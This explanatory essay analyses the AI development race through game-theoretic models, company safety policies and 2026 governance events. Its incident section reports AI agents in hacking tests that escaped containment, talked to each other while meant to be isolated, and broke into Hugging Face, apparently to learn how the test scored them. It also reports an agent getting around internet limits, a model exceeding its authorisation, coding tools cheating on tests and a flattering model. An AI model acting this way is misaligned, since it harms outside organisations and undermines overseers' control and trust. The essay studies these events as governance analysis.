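Katzke and Futerman wrote six months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. They grant the assumptions behind his argument and ask what else would follow, without taking a position on whether superintelligence will be as powerful as he expects. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

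If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might choose a limited cyber or conventional attack and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They identify three ways for the United States to race without much risk of attack, and find fault with each. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might hide its project, but it could hardly conceal the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no lead that would let it slow down for safety.

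Theft creates a similar problem. The United States cannot stay far ahead if China can steal American research, but blocking that theft gives China more reason to use force.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, but it does not show how likely an attack would be. A government that shared Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of war might accept that risk.

Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence either. They point out that an AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be fatal. They also think only very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to match or stop slower progress. Fast progress would leave researchers little time to check whether their control methods still worked on each new system.

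Even if the United States kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. They could carry out a coup, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing such a system would take time and public debate, and a secret race would allow little of either.

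The critique applies only to AI that would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that weaker AI might simply make a country richer as its companies adopted it, and they distinguish racing to superintelligence from trying to keep a general lead in technology.

### Accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one

A government might know all this and still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. The other 10 percent is a risk to human survival. If the United States holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A state that cares only about its own survival considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent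 risk.

The choice looks different for humanity as a whole. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, American restraint would leave a 2 percent chance of a disaster for everyone (a tenth of 20 percent), while building the system would raise it to 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life with the first atomic test. They do not expect governments to be so unselfish, and they look for an argument that would persuade a selfish one.

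The example leaves out the risk of war. If going ahead also carried an 11 percent chance of a ruinous attack, the United States' total risk would rise to about 20 percent, and it would gain nothing by building the system. The example also treats the 20 percent as fixed. If American restraint made China less likely to build superintelligence and the figure fell below 10 percent, a selfish government would hold back too.

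### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with the following payoffs. (The numbers printed in their paper fit its argument only if one reads the column player's first.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

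If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries race and a much better one in which both hold back.

Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when

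q > 1/9

A government would therefore hold back even if it thought its rival was more likely than not to cheat. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff, as the next table shows. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Lone racer's payoff | Restraint is better if the rival's restraint is more likely than |
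|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No probability is high enough |

Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Just below 10, it is still a trust dilemma, but each side would hold back only if it were almost sure the other would too, so a small doubt could start a race.

Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet their table scores holding back alone only one point below a race between the two. If that payoff were −50 instead of 0, a state would do better to hold back only if its rival was more than 86 percent likely to do the same. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but inspectors would have to be much more reliable than under the original payoffs.

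### RAND's model

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Abraham and colleagues use it to analyse AGI, which they define as a sharp break from existing AI. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice. They assume that AGI is certain to arrive and that exactly one country gets it first.

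The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the second receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI after someone else has developed it. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war, even if the slower country finishes first.

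Both countries accelerate, whatever they expect the other to do, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate, which is the increase in its chance of finishing first multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If, for illustration, A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 times 60, or 12. The average payoffs are as follows.

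| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerating alone | 72 | 62 |
| Choosing the baseline alone | 48 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |

When the danger is set at 10, each country prefers to accelerate whatever the other does, and both end up with a payoff of 60 instead of 70. When it is set at 20, neither would accelerate if it trusted the other not to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The RAND report therefore contains both accounts, and the size of the danger determines which one applies.

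But RAND's version usually requires more trust. In the model, restraint is better only if the probability that the rival holds back exceeds the gain from accelerating alone divided by the cost. In the example, that threshold is 12 divided by 20, or 60 percent. For it to fall to Katzke and Futerman's one in nine, the cost would have to be 108, more than the whole value of finishing first.

Abraham and colleagues set the prize and the danger separately, although they mention that the danger might grow with the prize. Katzke and Futerman essentially argue that it does, because an AI powerful enough to dominate the world is also powerful enough to start a war or destroy its owner. This favours restraint only if the danger grows at least as fast as the prize. If a more powerful AI doubled the gap between first and second place to 120, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 24, and a loss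 of 20 would no longer deter anyone.

The RAND model also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. Suppose Washington rates the danger at 10 and Beijing rates it at 20. Washington then accelerates whatever it expects Beijing to do. If Beijing can predict this, it also does better to accelerate, with a payoff of 50 instead of the 38 it would get by holding back. The less worried government leads both to accelerate, so convincing only one of them that the danger is serious would not be enough to prevent a race.

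The basic model assumes that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues suggest changing this assumption, which could have a large effect. If the cost were 10 when one country accelerated and 25 when both did, each would still prefer to accelerate if the other held back. But if a country were certain that its rival would accelerate, it would get 48 by holding back and only 45 by accelerating too. The game would then be chicken, and each government would benefit from persuading the other that it would never slow down. Tough talk about winning the race could therefore be a rational tactic, at least as long as only one side used it.

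### When the countries can choose again

Governments can revise their AI policies every year. In a second version of the RAND model, the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and the chance that it arrives is the same in every round. Until then, they benefit from ordinary AI progress. They can agree to keep to the baseline as long as both do so, and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement.

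A country that cheats then gets a head start for only one round, but it faces the extra danger until AGI arrives. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is still 12 but the loss from the extra danger is only 3, which would make cheating very tempting if the countries chose only once. If both countries earn the same from ordinary AI at either pace, the agreement can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 25 percent. At 10 percent, the expected gain from the head start is 1.2, which is less than the loss of 3. At 40 percent, the expected gain is 4.8, and the agreement breaks down.

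Those earnings could make restraint easier or harder. If two careful countries earn more than two reckless ones, perhaps because customers trust their products, the extra earnings alone can sustain the agreement when AGI is far enough away. But if a country can win new customers by accelerating quickly, it has another reason to cheat.

The model keeps the annual chance of AGI constant, but that chance would probably rise as the technology improved. An agreement that was stable at 10 percent a year would fail once the figure passed 25 percent. If both sides knew when this would happen, the agreement might never start. Just before that date, neither could deter cheating by threatening to punish it, since both would be about to accelerate anyway. The same reasoning then applies to the year before, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help governments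 hold back, because none can be sure that it has reached the last round.

Repeated play does not always encourage restraint. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. This is compatible with the other RAND result, because repeated games usually have many equilibria. Countries can use future rounds to reward restraint, but also to retaliate. Root adds shared dangers last, and only these could make cooperation possible.

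### Whether one side's restraint would influence the other

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, scored as a supporter of racing might score it. A country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the score for both racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

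This is true only in a narrow sense. If the rival holds back, both choices are now worth 3, but if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and restraint is worth 0, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival should race. If the score for racing alone fell to 2.5, restraint would be better when the rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but a tie when the rival holds back is not enough to support restraint.

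Their better argument is that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. If the United States races, that could persuade China that it has to race too, whereas American restraint might not. Suppose China has an 80 percent chance of holding back if the United States does, and a 20 percent chance if the United States races. With the revised scores, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. If China's chance of holding back were 80 percent either way, racing would be slightly better, at 2.6 against 2.4. The case for holding back first therefore depends on China noticing American restraint and responding to it, which is possible in RAND's repeated game but not in the single-choice version.

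The early nuclear age partly supports this. Hiroshima prompted Stalin's crash programme, but the Allies' race against Germany shows that restraint helps only if the other side can see it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

They also reject the argument that developers should hurry because researchers need more advanced AI to learn how to make AI safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of AI before a more dangerous one arrives. Making AI do what its developers intend would also address only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they discuss. It would not by itself prevent deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, or a gradual handover of power to AI by people trying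 to stay competitive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the 2026 paper on the triple risk of a race, with a third author, so its similar conclusions are not independent support. Rendall and colleagues do add a problem that a two-player game leaves out. When many developers could build superintelligence, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five other developers each have a 60 percent chance of holding back, independently of one another. The chance that all five hold back is only 8 percent, which is too low to justify holding back even with Katzke and Futerman's generous payoffs. Few organisations could afford to compete at the frontier, so the problem is smaller than the number of companies working on AGI might suggest. But an agreement between two governments would still have to bind the companies in both countries.

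Rendall and colleagues propose sharing safety research even if broader agreements fail, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. A government could share this research without trusting its rival. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Sharing research may have a drawback, based on RAND's model. If it cut the cost of accelerating from 20 to 10 in the example above, two countries that would have raced anyway would each get 60 instead of 50. But two countries that had been holding back would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race and each would get 60 instead of 70. Sharing is therefore most clearly worthwhile when a race is already under way.

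### What a lone winner could keep

These papers disagree mainly about how much a country could keep if it raced alone and won. In RAND's model, the first country gets its prize, minus a loss that both sides share. Katzke and Futerman think a winner would probably lose most of the prize through war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy, so they score racing alone at 2 and mutual restraint at 10.

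*Against racing to AGI* gives further reasons to doubt the value of winning the race. A country may never be able to overpower a rival that is only one step behind in AI capability. It might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and laggards could prevent this by stealing models, training their own on the leader's published outputs or sabotaging its data centres. If an intelligence explosion did produce a large enough lead, it would also increase the chance that no human controlled the result. Rendall and colleagues add that even if an American project succeeded, the United States would still have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without intolerable losses.

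As a rough illustration, suppose a government values secure dominance at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and any failure at 0. If it has an 80 percent chance at each of three successive steps (avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and preserving its own constitution), it has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at all three. Racing alone is then worth 10.2, slightly more than mutual restraint, so the game is just barely a prisoner's dilemma. If each chance is 75 percent, racing alone is worth 8.4, and the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 39 percent likely to do the same. Nobody can currently estimate these chances to within five percentage points, so experts who broadly agree about the dangers could still disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

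The value of 20 is also disputable. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want safety rather than dominance. Such a state would value victory no more than secure mutual restraint, so any serious risk of failure would make racing alone the worse choice. Their conclusion is weaker for a government that wants supremacy for its own sake, and some of the Trump administration's statements about winning suggest that it does.

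A less powerful AI would be a smaller prize but easier to keep. If it brought large profits but could not disarm anyone, rivals would have little reason to start a war over it, and its owners would find it harder to overthrow their own government. The prisoner's dilemma would then be a more natural description of the choice to race or hold back. Countries could therefore have sensible reasons to compete over ordinary AI, and discover that they were close to building a decisive one only when it had become hardest to agree on restraint.

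All of these models also treat a country as a single player with one set of interests. Katzke and Futerman count the end of American democracy as a loss for the United States, which it would be for most Americans. But a president or company head who expected to control the superintelligence might see it as a gain. That person could prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, even if racing alone was much worse for the country. Better inspections would reassure the other side about what the country was building but would not remove this motive, because the leader would want to race even if the rival was certain to hold back.

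## How AI companies behaved under competition, 2025 and 2026

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer precautions when they fear losing. Miles Brundage writes in his essay for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that corner-cutting is "already happening today as a result of fierce competition". He supports this with evidence about how long companies test their models and how well they protect them from theft.

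### Brundage's evidence

AI companies usually publish a "system card" with a major new model, describing how they tested it. Brundage notes that by 2025 these documents typically reported a few days to a few weeks of external testing. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He accepts that companies had become better at testing, which explains part of the change. It doesn't explain all of it, because they were not also fixing more faults before release. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems. The Decoder also mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

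Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024, and Anthropic did not claim until May 2025 that it could keep out sophisticated non-state attackers.

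The evidence on testing points to competition more strongly than the evidence on security does, because one would expect companies in a hurry to run shorter tests that still miss known kinds of fault. However, Brundage also says that nobody yet knows how to control these systems reliably, and that trial-and-error training can reward a system for appearing to solve a problem. A few more months of testing might have revealed the cheating without fixing it. Weak security is harder to blame on rivals, because a company with no competitors would also struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service, although it could wait before building anything so worth stealing.

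Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has produced more alignment work, because companies that want to release new models quickly also need better ways of making them behave. This is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as flattery or broken code. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, and they cannot see how a company handles its unreleased models.

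### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

Brundage also cites the companies' written policies as evidence. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards a model needs before OpenAI can release it or develop it further. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

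If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and provide evidence that they are. The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

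The clause has a sensible basis. If terrorists can already get all the help they need from an unguarded model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But the same reasoning makes the condition about overall risk easier to meet when a rival has behaved badly, because OpenAI would be adding to a danger that was already large. If every company had a clause like this, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer while believing that its own change made little difference. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

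The requirement for a public announcement restrains OpenAI, because using the clause would mean telling its customers and critics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it would revise the framework, mainly to cover the dangers of training and testing powerful models as well as releasing them.

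### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's safety depends partly on what the others do. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in a remark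 repeated by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic's statement to Business Insider also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

One company dropped a safety commitment and gave its rivals as a reason, which is the clearest evidence in the record that competition weakens such commitments. Its argument is close to Katzke and Futerman's example of a government that creates one risk to avoid a larger one from someone else.

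Competition was not the only reason. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had also been slow to act on safety. The old policy also implied some protections that no single company could provide. RAND considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

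A company with no rivals would also have faced ambiguous tests and security it could not achieve, but it could have stopped until the tests improved without being overtaken. Competition made it riskier to wait for solutions to these problems, even though it did not cause them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative" but stresses that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection when it dropped the promise. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. The analysis also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Competitors can evidently copy each other's precautions as well as rush to keep up with each other, at least while the precautions are affordable.

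### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the new approach and contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
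| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has adopted a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has committed to use a clear lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped a leader would. By CA23's estimate, that would give it less than a month for safety work, and the commitment ends when the lead does. By also committing to match careful competitors, Anthropic treats the contest as a trust dilemma.

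Neither covers a close race against companies whose precautions are poor or unknown, which is where the mathematical models predict the most danger. Anthropic may still pause in that situation, and its policy has said so explicitly since April 2026, according to the log of changes in Anthropic (2026). In the current version, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it has not promised to. It can also change its remaining promises, and it revised the policy four times between February and July, though mostly in minor ways.

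### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.) Hundreds of agents took part and exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

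The published accounts suggest that weak containment and the agents' own conduct both contributed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Better containment might have stopped the agents, but its weakness does not explain why they tried to escape. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test would score them.

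OpenAI does not name haste as a cause in its post, though a company would have little reason to volunteer that. Haste could have mattered because monitoring takes computing power away from other work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company that monitored everything with a fixed amount of computing power could do about a sixth less of that work. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a loss of speed in return for safety, which a company in a close race has a reason to avoid.

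However, OpenAI may simply have misjudged which tests were dangerous, as a company without rivals might also have done. In late July, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Both companies were under pressure to move quickly, but they were also testing abilities that earlier models lacked.

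### Pauses in the middle of a race

After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. It postponed its largest planned training run while it studied how smaller versions behaved.

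Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to stop an activity if the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about it and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company accepted delays despite the pressure to compete. It said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant amount of work was still on hold. It moved safety research to the new systems first.

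OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 7 August the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It let some work on Astra continue under the new controls and kept other work paused. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after reaching its conclusion about the model's hacking ability.

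The framework therefore affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI judged its own compliance. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or a deputy can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but no outside body has to approve it. An observer cannot tell from the dates whether OpenAI finished the necessary work quickly or decided it had done enough because it wanted to launch.

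The largest training run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile stopped external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

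OpenAI's competitors kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing shows that OpenAI gave up a release without an agreement that anyone else would do the same. Most of the work on a model comes before its launch, so the dates do not show how fast Anthropic or Google was training at the time.

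These events are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the race claim, that no company can ever slow down alone, but they fit a weaker version better. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model get no warning before a disaster. OpenAI had a warning, and afterwards it added precautions that it could have taken before. The damage was limited enough for the company to learn from it, which might not be true of an accident with a much more powerful system.

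OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that exceeds its authority is a bad product and could expose its maker to lawsuits, and agents that can escape from a test might damage the company's own systems. Rinehart's argument works well here because the danger to the public was also a danger to the business. A more revealing case would be a model that worked reliably and that customers liked, but that carried a small risk of catastrophe for everyone else.

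### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

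Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter's signatories want the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, saying it expects that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Thezvi argues that the groundwork has to be laid early, because otherwise companies and governments will be unable to coordinate or will have to do so by much worse means. RAND's model of restraint also supports starting early.

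The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that his company had helped with the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge that no company can risk slowing down on its own. Their testimony is useful because they see the pressure directly, but it is also convenient for them, since it makes the government responsible for a problem that their own companies are creating. OpenAI's pauses that summer showed that a company could withstand at least a short delay.

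Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote in an essay called *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In August he had told reporters that he felt great urgency to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. Unsolved safety problems are a reason for OpenAI to slow down, but the prospect of other companies building equally dangerous systems could be a reason to stay ahead of them.

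### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: first, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them; second, companies would coordinate on the pace of progress; and third, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". ANI reported these replies in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

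Admitting evaluators is the easiest step to agree on, because it requires little of companies and slows nobody down. It could also make the next step more practical, because evaluators inside each company could reveal the hidden progress that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But they would help only if companies let them tell competitors or a regulator what they found. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show how reluctant a company can be to share the details that matter most to its rivals.

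Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Like OpenAI's pauses, the delay is evidence that companies can act alone. However, delaying one product to fix a known problem does not commit a company to any limit on how fast it develops the next one.

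President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures resemble Amodei's first step more than his second, since a company could satisfy an auditor and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

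METR's assessment of Anthropic mostly covers the year before Amodei's essay, so it cannot show whether he later slowed his company down. But the speed-up METR found makes his proposal more urgent, because coordination takes time and AI would be helping the companies move faster while they negotiated.

### Whether competition was the cause

Nobody has observed these companies without rivals, so any judgment about the effect of competition depends on comparing them with their own past. Between 2023 and 2026 competition became fiercer, but the models also became far more capable, the companies earned much more money and the US government became more hostile to regulation. Any of these changes could have led companies to shorten tests or weaken promises. They could also have led to more safety work, because a company with powerful systems and many customers has more to lose from an accident.

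There is stronger evidence that competition changed what AI companies promised than that it changed what they did. OpenAI and Anthropic both added provisions about rivals to their safety policies, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for abandoning its promise to pause. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and both companies later interrupted training when no policy about competitors required it. Brundage's figures on testing suggest that competition also affected conduct, but those figures could reflect haste, better methods or both.

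Comparing decisions inside one company would give better evidence. If managers cut testing short when a competitor was about to launch, but not when they had a comfortable lead, better methods or new technology would not easily explain the difference. To check this, outsiders would need the company's internal schedules, which evaluators working inside the company might be able to see.

Anthropic's policy also allows a future test of whether the company was sincere in blaming its rivals for the weaker promise it made in February 2026, or preferred that explanation to admitting that it wants to grow. Anthropic has promised that if competitors can show they have contained the risks from their most capable models, it will match their precautions and delay its own work until it does. If it then refused, that would suggest competition was an excuse for the February decision rather than its cause.

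## What danger remains when there is no rival

Nobody has observed AI companies without competitors, but we can work out what could still go wrong under plans for superintelligence that would remove the competition. If nearly all the danger would disappear with the race, then the race is the main danger. One plan would put a single international project in charge of building superintelligence, and another would stop everyone from building it.

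### One project for the whole world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which Katzke and Futerman cite as an example of how far cooperation might go. Its member states would jointly support it as the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would ban all other such work. With no competitor to beat, its engineers could test each system for as long as they liked.

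The consortium's members would have to enforce the arrangement themselves, by stopping projects in other countries and finding secret ones in their own. That is nearly the same job as enforcing a ban, but the consortium would also own something worth stealing. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. The consortium would teach scientists from rival states how to build superintelligence, and a member that left could take its scientists home with that knowledge.

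Competition might therefore continue inside the project unless its members trusted it to last. A government that expected the consortium to break up would want its own people to learn as much as possible first, and might push for faster progress while it still had access. American and Chinese engineers could each suspect the other side of hiding instructions in the system.

Even without a rival, the engineers might lose control of the superintelligence they built, and the people in charge might use it to rule everyone else.

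### A ban on building it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the most detailed plan for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states could join later.

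The draft would limit the number of computing operations used to train a model. It would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave anything smaller uncontrolled. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so companies could not train new models of that size, though people could keep using existing ones.

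To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check how the owners used the chips. Nobody could keep more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would need about two years to reach the upper limit, but only a week to reach the lower one.

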